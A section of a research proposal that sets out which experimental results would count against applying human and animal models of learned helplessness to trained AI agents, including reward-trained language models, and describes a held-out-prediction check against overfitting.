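### Results that would count against the borrowing

The agent in this protocol should hold a belief about control because its designers trained it on series in which that belief was useful, so finding one would mainly show that the measurements work. Lieder and colleagues, among others, proposed their models for animals and people whose experience had not been arranged this way, and Schulz and Scheuber want evidence from machines that were not built to fit a theory. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the tests on agents that learned ordinary tasks, including language models trained by reward.

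If the specially trained agent's choices didn't follow the estimated prior, or if changing the supposed belief didn't affect them, there would be little reason to trust the same method on an agent whose beliefs are unknown.

For ordinary agents, the strongest evidence against the borrowed models would be yoked copies doing no worse than unexposed ones, even after many uncontrollable environments. Default passivity could still explain a benefit from control, but developers would have no reason to look for a learned belief that control is absent. The models would also lose support if free rewards restored trying as well as earned ones did, because the agents would then need richer rewards rather than proof that their actions matter. If the harm remained when the agents' memory was empty and also slowed learning on unrelated tasks, the standard remedies for lost plasticity would be the sensible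 treatment.

A subtler failure is that the models might describe the agents' choices well only after researchers pick a new starting belief, planning horizon and measure of similarity for each experiment. With that much freedom, the models could fit almost any behavior. To guard against this, researchers should choose these settings using one group of agents, then use them unchanged to predict another group's choices.
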